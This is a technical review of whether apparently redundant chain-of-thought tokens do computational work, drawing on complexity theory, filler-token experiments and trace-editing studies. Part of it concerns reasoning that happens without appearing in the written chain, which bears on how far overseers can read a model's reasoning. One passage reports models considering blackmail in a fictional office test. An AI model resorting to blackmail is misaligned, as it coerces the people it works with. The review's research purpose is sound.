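# Whether apparently redundant tokens in chain of thought do computational work

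## What counts as a redundant token, and what could it be doing?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied a reasoning model that wrote about 144 sentences, or 4,200 tokens, for each answer to ten hard mathematics problems. Much of the text in a chain of thought looks like waste because the model restates the question, repeats numbers it has already worked out, or writes "wait" and goes over the same sum again. Every token takes computing time and energy, so developers would like to train models to leave such text out. Whether they can do so safely depends on what the text does inside the network, which can't be determined just by reading it.

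### How a transformer writes a chain of thought

Most language models are transformers. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a fixed stack of layers (48 in the model that Bogdan and colleagues studied), and each layer adds something to it. The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state. One part of each layer processes every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a query, compares it with the keys of earlier positions, and mixes their values, weighted by how well the keys match the query. No position can use information from text that comes after it.

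After its last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A selection rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the process starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) treats the forward pass, the selection and the appending as separate operations because an experimenter can interfere with each one independently.

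In practice, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, so that only the newest token has to go through the layers. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cache is not a private memory, since it holds nothing the network could not recompute from the tokens alone. It compares the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and who can, in each interval, read a whiteboard and add one word to it. This slightly understates what the model can do, because the cache saves it from redoing old work, and a new position can read intermediate results that the network computed at earlier ones. But the new position can use each result only in layers after the one that produced it.

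Suppose a 48-layer network has a useful result ready at layer 40. Attention carries information along the text and up through the layers, never down, so anything that builds on the result, at this position or any later one, has eight layers left to work with. Adding a thousand dots after it doesn't change that. If the model instead writes the result out as a token, that token enters at the bottom, and all 48 layers can work on it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that written tokens are the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a transformer.

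This is the difference between parallel computation, which many positions can do side by side in the same layers, and serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. A token that somebody supplies in advance gives the network one more position to compute at. A token that the model samples and reads back can also lengthen the chain of dependent operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put numbers on how little mere length adds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they bound the longest chain of simple operations in one forward pass at 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds 20 operations to more than eleven thousand. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, express the same point as width against depth: filler widens the computation, and only tokens that the model feeds back deepen it. (That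 chain of thought gives transformers access to inherently serial problems is a theorem of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.)

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries only about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960. If the final hidden state held several plausible next steps, only the chosen word would pass back to the model's first layer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes the rest as discarded at decoding.

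Sampling a token therefore adds serial depth only if the token depends on work that the upper layers did. A word-for-word copy of the question, even one the model writes itself, gives the bottom layers no information they didn't already have. This is why He and colleagues group a restatement of the question with dots when they ask what can replace a chain of thought. If copying the question helps, it probably helps in some other way.

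### One trace, labelled

A token is redundant here if a reader who has seen the text before it learns nothing new from it. Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 18 pencils, and packs the rest equally into 5 bags. How many pencils go into each bag? A wordy trace might read as follows.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| . . . . . . . . | Filler |
| The shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, sells 18 and packs the rest into 5 bags. | Restated question |
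| 4 × 12 = 48. | New result |
| Taking the pencils that the shop sold away from the pencils that it had to begin with, we find that 48 − 18 = 30. | New result in padded prose |
| So 30 pencils are left, and they have to go into 5 bags. | Restated value, with the next subgoal |
| 30 ÷ 5 = 6. | New result |
| Wait. | "Wait" |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 18 = 30, 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Yes. | Repeated check |
| Each bag holds 6 pencils. | Final answer |

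A reader needs only the three equations. The dots are unusual because models rarely write them unprompted, and experimenters usually insert them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses "filler" more broadly and would include the restated question, because repeating it takes hardly any computation. The restated question is worth distinguishing from the dots because it carries information that they do not.

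The line about 30 pencils and 5 bags is a connective step. It states no new result but links earlier results to the next one by recalling a value, naming a subgoal, or both. Connective steps are the hardest kind to judge because they look like padding to a reader but occur where the model has to choose its next operation.

Other papers classify redundancy differently. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) distinguishes repeating the task from re-describing a plan the model has already laid out, and classifies circular self-debate separately, as overthinking. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) divides the trace at the first correct answer, which in the pencil example means after "30 ÷ 5 = 6". Text after that point cannot have helped to find the answer, though on another problem the same kind of checking might have caught a mistake.

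### Five possible functions

Redundant text could give the network room for parallel computation. Pfau and colleagues describe how this would work on a task that asks whether any three items in a list sum to zero. The network adds a different pair of items at each dot, and no dot's sum depends on another's. A later layer then looks, at each dot, for a third item that brings the sum to zero, and the answer position combines the results. The pencil problem offers little of this kind of work, because each of its three sums depends on the one before. In the experiments of *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler helped when it came between the question and the answer but had no effect when it came before the question. This is what one would expect if the network uses the extra positions to work on the question, since those positions need access to it.

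A redundant token could also carry a step of serial computation, because a token that tells a human reader nothing new can still record a result the network had to compute. "Taking away" in the padded sentence is redundant to a person who has read the problem, because they know that selling means subtracting. The network may have needed most of its layers to arrive at subtraction, and once the words are on the page it doesn't have to compute this again.

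Redundant tokens could also make a result easier to access. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a result that the network has not yet computed from one that it has computed but cannot reach at the layer where it needs it. Restating a value might fix the second problem, since the second "30" is close to the division and enters at the first layer beside the words "are left". They added a device to Qwen3-8B that writes late-layer results back into earlier layers, leaving the model otherwise unchanged. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the device raised accuracy from 44.5% to 49.5%, while asking for a chain of thought raised it only to 44.7%. On grade-school arithmetic, adding the device to a chain of thought cut the average output from 1,002 tokens to 691 with no loss of accuracy, so perhaps a third of that text had been compensating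 for a missing internal connection. The saving could have another explanation, though, because the version in this test runs the whole stack twice, with late results entering early layers on the second run. By the argument above, that adds serial depth as well as improving access.

Redundant tokens can steer the model, because the words already on the page change what kind of text is likely to follow, and the model may reason better in one kind than in another. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the large open model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of a set of multiplications right when the prompt held ten worked examples. Adding Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but adding the names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. Extra positions cannot explain that drop. Ordinary prose can also steer a model. In *Thought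 Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model decide whether to interview job candidates, and measured how each type of sentence in its reasoning shifted the decision. Sentences to the effect of "but the question is whether he should be interviewed", which only restate the task, raised the chance of a yes by between 1 and 7.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé. The researchers attribute this to the sentence reminding the model that the decision is about an interview, which has a lower bar than a job offer.

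Finally, the token may do nothing. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training reward that depends only on the correctness of the answer never makes it optimal to stop. That explains why surplus text would survive training, but it does not identify which tokens are surplus.

These functions overlap. Restating a value adds a position, puts the number closer to the tokens that follow, and influences their style, so we can't identify the mechanism just from finding that the restatement helps.

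### What the tests can show

The simplest experiment is to insert text and see how the answer changes. If accuracy rises, something about the insertion helped, but handwritten text may be unlike anything the model would have produced at that point. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were contemplating blackmail in a fictional office. Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail, while sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had generated in that context sometimes eliminated it. If handwritten text has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that its content doesn't matter. This may be less of a problem in mathematics, where the models ignored only 9% of the handwritten insertions, against 32% of the self-generated ones.

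Deletion, by contrast, can make a sentence look less important than it is. When an experimenter removes a sentence and lets the model continue, the content often comes back a few lines later. Macar and colleagues had to resample repeatedly to keep it out, and then found that some sentences that had looked no more important than others did matter. When the experimenter instead holds the rest of the trace fixed, the later lines still contain whatever the deleted sentence led to.

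A length-matched control replaces the text with useless text of equal length, which separates the effect of content from that of the number of positions. He and colleagues replaced the finished chains of four open reasoning models with filler, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The content therefore mattered, but a test on the whole chain can't show whether any particular token did. The control also isn't always neutral, as the animal names show. Boman warns more generally that if an edit changes the error rate, the system is sensitive to that edit, but the edited stage isn't necessarily the only cause.

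Researchers can also intervene on hidden states directly. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) scores each token of a chain in two ways. The necessity score measures how much less likely the right answer becomes after erasing the token's hidden state. The sufficiency score measures how much more likely the right answer becomes after transplanting that state into a run with no chain. On 100 chains from a small model, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.07). The top 30% of tokens in each ranking overlapped by 28%, about what two random lists would share. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scores capture complementary things. A more cautious conclusion is that "important token" has no single meaning until the operation is specified. Erasure also gives the network a state that never occurs in normal use, so some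 of the damage may come from the unusual input.

Retraining tests whether a model can learn to do without the token. Zhao and colleagues trained models on chains from which they had cut 10% to 50% of the tokens. When the models then wrote freely, their outputs were only about 9% to 21% shorter on average, so they had put some of the text back. If a retrained model succeeds, it can do without the token, but the original model may still have used it. Failure is also ambiguous, because either the missing token or the training could be at fault. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained small transformers to track a long series of rotations. The models that wrote down every result succeeded, but those that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. Theory gives good reason to blame the missing steps in that task. But in a companion task, where a single pass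 suffices in theory, their models without a chain also failed, because training did not find the solution.

### Reading off an answer and writing the next step

Many tests stop a trace, force an answer, and count whatever the model did not need at that point as redundant. Zhai and colleagues do this by cutting traces from the end, and find that four reasoning models could lose 61% to 93% of their steps and still answer correctly. This measures whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer, which they distinguish from whether it wrote the step in vain.

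A step can be redundant in a finished trace but still needed while the model is writing it. In the pencil trace, if we delete the connective step after the trace is complete, the answer is still 6, because the model can read "30 ÷ 5 = 6". If we delete it before the model has written the division, the model might divide 48 by 5. He et al. found that shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, since the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. This doesn't show that the model could have written those sentences in random order.

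Bogdan and colleagues compared the two perspectives on the same traces. When they forced an answer after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. They also let the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times with a different one in its place. In this test, the largest effects came from sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked. A plan determines which calculations the model makes next, even though it contains no number that a forced answer could use. The comparison used only 20 traces from one model.

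## What can extra tokens add in theory?

Complexity theory uses Boolean circuits to distinguish precisely between parallel and serial work. A Boolean circuit computes an output bit by passing input bits through logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth determines how long the computation takes and size determines how much hardware it needs. One forward pass of a transformer is a circuit of this kind, and the theory of extra tokens is mostly about whether they make that circuit larger or deeper.

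### One forward pass as a circuit

The two most relevant classes of circuit here are AC0 and TC0. In both, the depth stays the same however long the input gets, and the size is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n². AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and each gate may read any number of inputs. They can add two long numbers, but they provably cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity) or whether its ones outnumber its zeros (majority). TC0 adds a majority gate, which outputs a one when more than half of its inputs are ones. This gate lets a circuit count, which is enough to compute parity, sort, multiply and divide.

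A constant-depth circuit can compute a forward pass. Each layer multiplies, divides and exponentiates short numbers, and adds up contributions from all the positions it attends to. A constant-depth circuit can do each of these operations, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. The circuit class depends on how many bits the network uses for each number. Averaging over n positions accurately enough to count them takes about log n bits, or ten bits for a thousand positions. A network with this "logarithmic precision" is in TC0. If the precision stays constant while the text grows, rounding makes the count inaccurate, and the network is in AC0.

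### What padding can reach

Filler makes the text longer without adding layers, so no polynomial amount of it can let a network solve problems outside its complexity class. Two papers in 2025 proved that networks with filler can solve every problem inside the class, which had been unclear until then.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses filler tokens to represent a circuit. Each filler token stands for one gate or one wire, and its positional encoding records what it connects to. One transformer layer copies the values of finished gates onto the wire tokens, and the next adds up the wires at each gate and applies a threshold, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. With polynomially many filler tokens, fixed-depth transformers can compute exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision, and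 exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision.

London and Kanade also proved that filler tokens let constant-precision transformers solve more problems. Without filler, a transformer has only n positions for an input of length n, so a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can imitate it, and some AC0 problems need larger circuits. This proof allows different weights for each input length. When one procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, their result is weaker. It compares networks of the same fixed depth and needs more than polynomially many filler tokens to show a separation.

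Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use logic in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* to show that transformers with padding tokens can solve any TC0 problem. Any such problem can be written as a formula whose variables range over positions in the input. For an input of length n, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to k variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own padding token. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula for all the assignments at once. Checking whether any three items in a list sum to zero would take three variables, so a list of 100 items would need a million padding tokens. Other methods need fewer tokens for that problem, but the example shows how many the general construction uses. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect much from adding a few dozen dots.

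Padding does not make up for missing layers. London and Kanade proved that for constant-precision transformers of any fixed depth, there are problems that some deeper padded transformer can solve but the shallower one can't, even with polynomially many padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal got padded transformers beyond TC0 only by looping, which means running the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs.

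| Set-up | What grows with the input | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Filler, constant precision | Width | AC0 |
| Filler, logarithmic precision | Width | TC0 |
| Filler, with layers looped (log n)ᵈ times | Width and, slowly, depth | TCᵈ, the same kind of circuit with depth (log n)ᵈ |
| Written chain of polynomial length | Width and depth | P, everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

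These are theorems about what some setting of the weights could do. London and Kanade's construction stores a whole wiring diagram in the position codes, and a trained model would have to learn something equivalent. With filler tokens, their two-layer transformers did learn parity, which the same networks apparently could not learn without them. Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise attention by having each head attend only to the positions with the highest score, with ties weighted equally. Ordinary attention can approximate this up to a given length, but the approximation breaks down on longer texts.

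### What a written chain can reach, and how long it must be

With a chain of thought, a model can solve the problems in P because it can write down each state of a computation and read it back to work out the next. At constant precision, the gap between filler and a chain is proven, because parity is in P but outside AC0. At logarithmic precision, the gap depends on the conjecture that some problems in P lie outside TC0.

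"Polynomial length" doesn't specify how many tokens a particular problem needs. Amiri and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds for transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads a single position. For parity and multiplication, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input's length. But both problems are in TC0, so a transformer with softer attention and logarithmic precision can in principle solve them with no chain. *Ceiling of a Task*, in which He and colleagues compared filler with written chains, tested this on small transformers. Without a chain, they solved parity in 15 of 18 training runs when they had a training target at every position. When trained only on the final answer, they reached 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings and did no better than chance on longer ones. The linear bound therefore depends on the kind of attention assumed, and a model with softer attention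 may still need a chain because it can't learn to solve the problem without one.

Choices such as position codes, normalisation, precision and the number of layers and heads also change what a transformer can express, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026). The paper finds that a network mixing attention with DeltaNet layers, which carry a running state along the text, can use a shorter chain.

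In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) derive linear lower bounds on chain length from a limit on how much information can pass from one part of a text to the next. In their model of a transformer, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), the input can be split at any point, and the later part can use only a fixed number of bits summarising the earlier part and a fixed number of tokens from it. Under that limit, three tasks need a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to the input: majority, triplet matching (finding three items in a list that fit together) and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Repeating the input removes the limit, but the copy is as long as the input. When the researchers held OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to small token budgets, it failed on these tasks. This fits the bounds but is fairly weak support for them, because a growth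 rate doesn't determine the budget at which a given model should start to fail, and a model may do badly on a tight budget for other reasons.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues ask what a particular trained transformer, regardless of training method, can still do if it loses the content of its chain of thought.

Take five cups in a row, A B C D E, and two moves. Move *a* sends the first cup to second place, the second to third and the third to first. Move *b* does the same with the last three places. Starting from ABCDE, the moves *a, b, a, b* give

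CABDE → CAEBD → ECABD → ECDAB.

A single move turns each arrangement into the next. The order of the moves matters, because *a* then *b* gives CAEBD, while *b* then *a* gives EABCD. Such moves can produce 60 rearrangements, which together form the group A5. The task, known as the word problem of the group, is to find the combined effect of n rearrangements, each drawn at random from the 60. A model that writes the combined effect so far after each rearrangement solves the task in n easy steps, whereas guessing gives the right answer one time in 60.

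A network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs instead of working from left to right, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes two rounds for 4 moves and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds is far smaller than n, but it still grows with n, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Filler doesn't help, because each round needs the results of the previous one. If the moves were clicks of a dial with 60 positions, the network could add them up instead, which TC0 circuits can do at any length.

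He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach on it. The ceiling is 100% for the dial. For A5, they adapt an argument from Miles and Viola (2013) to show that it is 1/60 plus a term that vanishes as n grows. A circuit can do better than guessing on the group of all 120 arrangements of five cups, which also allows simple swaps. It can rule out half of the possible answers by counting the odd moves, which doubles its accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60. The ceiling also depends on how often each input occurs. If nearly all A5 inputs contained at most three moves that change the arrangement, a shallow circuit could find those moves and multiply them, and the ceiling would approach 100% even though shallow circuits would still fail on some inputs.

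Three theorems follow from one observation, that a constant number of forward passes, run one after another, is still a constant-depth circuit.

The first, *necessity*, concerns replacing the chain with text that does not depend on it. Suppose the model writes its chain, and an experimenter replaces it with dots, random tokens or a repeat of the question before asking for the answer. The passes that produced the original chain can no longer affect the answer. The remaining computation is a simple substitution followed by one pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. On the cup problem, that ceiling is chance, however the model is trained.

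The *depth* theorem covers replacements that imitate the chain. If the model's accuracy is p and the ceiling is c, the total variation distance between the model's chains and those of any constant-depth procedure is at least p − c. This distance is 0 when the two sources produce the same chains equally often and 1 when they never produce the same chain. For a model that always solves the cup problem, it is at least about 59/60. Each part of such a chain must build on earlier parts, through a number of rounds that increases with n.

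By the *locality* theorem, a single pass can extract the answer from the finished chain, because the model itself does so. By then, the model has done all the work that needs many rounds. In the cup problem, the answer is the last arrangement in the chain.

The chain need not be readable for any of this. The same arguments apply when a model feeds back vectors in place of words.

### Small networks on the cup problem

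He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on word problems of this kind. With a written chain, 4-layer networks solved A5 perfectly at every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. They also continued training partly trained networks with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Those networks reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains, and erasing the chains reduced accuracy to chance.

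The numbers match the theorem, but they don't show that depth caused the collapse. It also occurred on the dial problem, which a single pass can in principle solve. A network that has learned to copy the last item of its chain will fail without that item, whatever the task.

The networks trained to answer in one pass are better evidence. They had the correct running product as a training target at every position, so lack of feedback can't explain their failures. On the dial problem they were still perfect at length 128. On A5, they could track about 8 moves with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8, and longer inputs did not extend this range. We would expect this pattern if depth were the limit, though 8 layers can track a fairly long sequence without a chain.

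The theory is worse at predicting what networks learn. On another group of 60 elements, where the theoretical ceiling is 100%, the one-pass networks were right a quarter of the time at length 128. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on counting and guessed the rest. Other networks, trained with filler in place of the chain, learned nothing on any of the groups, not even the dial problem with 8 moves.

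### Reasoning models without their chains

The researchers then gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the A5 problem in which the model had to turn an object from one named orientation to another. Each prompt included a table showing where every rotation leads. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the largest model was right 62% of the time after 4 rotations and 29% after 8. When filler replaced the reasoning, every model scored at or near chance.

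The theorem doesn't explain this result. A trained 4-layer network can follow about 30 moves in one pass, so a far deeper model has enough layers to follow 4. It probably fails because it has never learned to do these lookups without writing them out. The control tasks support this explanation. He and colleagues expected filler to do little damage on the groups that a single pass can handle, but they report that it did just as much there as on A5. On a task of counting marked items, filler lowered the largest model's accuracy by 2 percentage points when the input was short and by 80 when it was longer. The fall in accuracy from 4 rotations to 8 also isn't good evidence for the paper's suggestion that bounded chains run out of depth, since 2,048 tokens is hundreds per rotation and accuracy on the dial problem fell as well.

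He and colleagues found that filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points across four models. The models still answered 13% to 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest model did best. On the AIME, a harder American school competition, filler lowered the largest model's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems. In each case the model had to answer immediately from the edited chain.

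The interpretation of those losses depends on the highest accuracy possible on the benchmark without a chain, which nobody knows. The accuracy this model kept without a chain is a lower bound. The lost accuracy includes both problems that need many rounds of work and problems that one pass could solve in principle but this model solves only in writing. The control tasks suggest that the second group may be large, so the results don't show that 52% to 82% of the problems require a chain.

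Filler is also a slightly harsh control. He and colleagues ran the same tests on checkpoints of Qwen3 models that they had trained further. In all 19 checkpoints that gave usable results, repeating the question to the length of the chain left accuracy 1 to 9 points higher than filler did, and an empty chain also beat filler. The repeated question did about as well as the empty chain, or a few points better. The overall pattern was the same in the several checkpoints trained with random rewards.

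When its AIME 2024 reasoning was cut to the first 25%, 50% or 75%, the largest model answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly, respectively. The correct answer already appeared in the remaining text for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. These figures are close, so the model was probably finding the answer in the text rather than completing the reasoning internally.

This fits with the small drop in accuracy when the experimenters shuffled whole sentences, although one of the further-trained checkpoints lost 9 points. Putting the tokens in random order was as bad as erasing everything. The models got 0% right on AIME, even though 33% to 45% of the scrambled chains still contained the answer string.

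He and colleagues attribute the damage from scrambling to the serial work of putting tokens back in order. Another of their results makes this hard to establish. They construct two networks that write identical chains for the A5 problem, with the answer repeated many times at the end, but read them differently. Before scrambling, both are always right. One answers with whatever arrangement occurs most often, so scrambling doesn't affect it. The other checks that the chain is in proper order and gives a fixed answer if it is not, so scrambling reduces its accuracy almost to chance. If accuracy survives an edit, the edited text still held enough information to produce the answer. If accuracy drops after scrambling, truncation or rewording, the cause may be how the network reads the text.

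### From whole chains to redundant tokens

All of these bounds concern what happens as inputs keep getting longer while the network stays the same. At any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table, so the bounds don't limit what a network can do on a problem with three sums, like the one about the pencils. A long proof or a program with thousands of steps is closer to the situation in the theorems.

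The A5 results at logarithmic precision also depend on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 is the class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows like log n, and combining cup moves in pairs is a computation of this kind. If the two classes were equal, the ceiling for A5 would be 100%. He et al. listed the question as open in September 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that in October AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other long-standing assumptions about how fast algorithms can be, so age alone is no longer much reason to trust a conjecture in this field. The constant-precision version of the theorems does not depend on whether TC0 is smaller than NC1, because it uses parity and AC0, where the limit is proven.

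Necessity concerns losing all of a chain's content, whereas trimming keeps most of it, and this is the larger gap for anyone who wants to shorten a chain. *Ceiling of a Task* does have one lemma about parts of a chain. Suppose a chain consists of a core and a remainder, and a constant-depth circuit could fill in the remainder from the question and the core. Then the depth theorem holds for the core alone. A restated question or a second copy of "30 pencils" belongs to the remainder, so it adds nothing to the serial depth that the theorem requires. It may still help a particular model, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on accuracy and does not guarantee that a model reaches it.

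Dispensable tokens can include new results too. In the cup problem, each arrangement follows from the previous one and one move, so a circuit could compute every second arrangement from the one before it. Half of the chain is therefore dispensable, although each entry is a new result. He and colleagues conclude that compression can continue until only steps that rely on earlier steps are left, after which accuracy falls to the ceiling. That seems too strict, because a model could merge steps two or ten at a time and still have a chain that grows with the input. Their conjecture allows for this, since it puts the minimum length for A5 at roughly n / log n steps rather than n. The logarithm makes sense because there are only polynomially many sequences of about log n moves, so a constant-depth circuit can hold a table of all their products.

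Their trained networks could not use any of this room, since those that wrote only every second arrangement never did better than chance. Skipping steps caused the failure, but the reason can't have been a lack of depth. Networks with the same 4 layers had followed about 30 moves in a single pass when training gave them a target at every position.

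## Do models answer better after meaningless filler?

In theory, filler can help a transformer with work that can be done in parallel, but a trained model may not have learned to use the extra positions. Until about 2025, most of the evidence suggested that language models had not. Several large models now answer better after filler without any special training, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the task, the model and the prompt.

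### The null results of 2023

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots and found that the dots did not help. Pfau and colleagues cite this result and another from the same year. On common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better after filler than when they answered immediately. GPT-4, though, improved on grade-school word problems but gained little or nothing on three other kinds of mathematics.

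The failures may have occurred because transformers cannot use filler, because these models had not learned to, or because the benchmarks contained the wrong kind of problem. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, looked at the second possibility by training models on filler from the start. During pretraining, they inserted a new, meaningless "pause" token at random places, at a rate of 10% of the sequence length. The models had to predict only the ordinary words. During fine-tuning and testing, the researchers put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

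A model with 1 billion parameters trained in this way beat a conventionally trained one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points, on a test of finding answers in a passage. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When Goyal and colleagues introduced the pauses only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. When they used pauses in pretraining and then dropped them, only two tasks clearly improved. So most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra positions when the model answered, but the model had to be trained on the pauses early to use them.

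Goyal and colleagues reported the better of the two pause counts for each task, which biases the comparison in favor of the pause model. But the pause model also saw less real text, because both models trained on 200 billion tokens and some of the pause model's were pauses.

### A task that needs the dots

Pfau and colleagues asked which problems and what kind of training would make filler useful. In their main task, 3SUM, each item in a list is a short string of digits, and the network must determine whether any three items add up to zero in every column, ignoring tens. The items 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. The number of triples grows with the cube of the list's length, so it helps to add the pairs in parallel at the filler dots.

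The networks had 4 layers and 34 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 10 million examples. With 6 items in the list, they learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, they reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66% without, which was close to guessing, even though the networks without dots made five times as many passes through the training data.

To check that the dots contributed to the computation, the researchers took a network trained on 14 items and 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% at about 60% of the original number. It makes sense that the network didn't need all the dots, because there were roughly twice as many dots as pairs to add.

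The networks learned this only when half of the training sequences had the pairwise sums written out where the other half had dots. No sum depended on another, so the network could learn the additions from the written sequences and do them at the dots without writing them out. Networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on 14 items in all three runs, no better than networks without filler.

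The researchers also tried written chains closer to how people work, where the result of one step decides whether the next is worth doing. Eight of nine networks trained on a mixture of these chains and dots gained nothing from the dots. The ninth did well but hardly relied on the dots, since it still reached 93% with a tenth of the usual number.

In a second task, the network had to count pairs that add up to zero. A code at the end of the list specified how the digits had been shifted, so the network couldn't start on the sums while reading the list. The filler was a copy of the shifted list with dots in between. The best of five networks reached 94% with this filler, against 79% with no intermediate tokens and 95% with a written chain of thought.

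Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, because ordinary text contains few worked solutions with a parallel structure. They also expected adding integers to be too simple for filler to help a large model. Later results do not fit either expectation very well.

### Large models with no training on filler

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent models solving mathematics problems without written reasoning did better when filler or extra copies of the problem followed the question. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots*, he found benefits in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which needed training to use the extra tokens. On questions that chain three facts together, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

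*Reading Between the Dots* extended these tests to large open models. Each prompt contained five solved examples that included filler, then a question, the filler, and the word "Answer". The model had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy without and with filler on four types of task.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
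| Sum of two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a name to be looked up | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21. What is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was given easier equations, with smaller constants. In the first task, the researchers kept only facts that the model could reliably recall when asked for them alone. Its mistakes there were therefore mostly failures to combine a fact with a number, and filler seems to have helped it combine them. DeepSeek V3's three-point gain on sums of two facts is harder to interpret. Counting filler changed 135 of its 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was so small that many others must have changed from right to wrong.

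The largest gains came on the equations, which look like the most serial of the four tasks. The example takes four operations in order: double 50, subtract 21, double the result, subtract 29. These gains don't contradict the theory, because a model with about 60 layers has room for four short operations in one pass. The prompt also contains irrelevant variables, and extra positions may help the model find the relevant ones.

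The results depend on more than the number of filler tokens. On the first task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order all gave similar gains, but scrambling the numbers or letters reduced the gain by about 10 points. Scrambled filler still beat no filler, so some filler probably interferes with the model's processing while also giving it extra positions to compute with.

The filler's position also matters. Filler before the question had no effect in these tests, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause". Filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on four-digit multiplication and 6.7 points on nested arithmetic, while filler before the question changed it by +1.6 and −1.6 points. Removing the part of the prompt that announced the filler made almost no difference, so the model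 wasn't simply following a hint to take more care.

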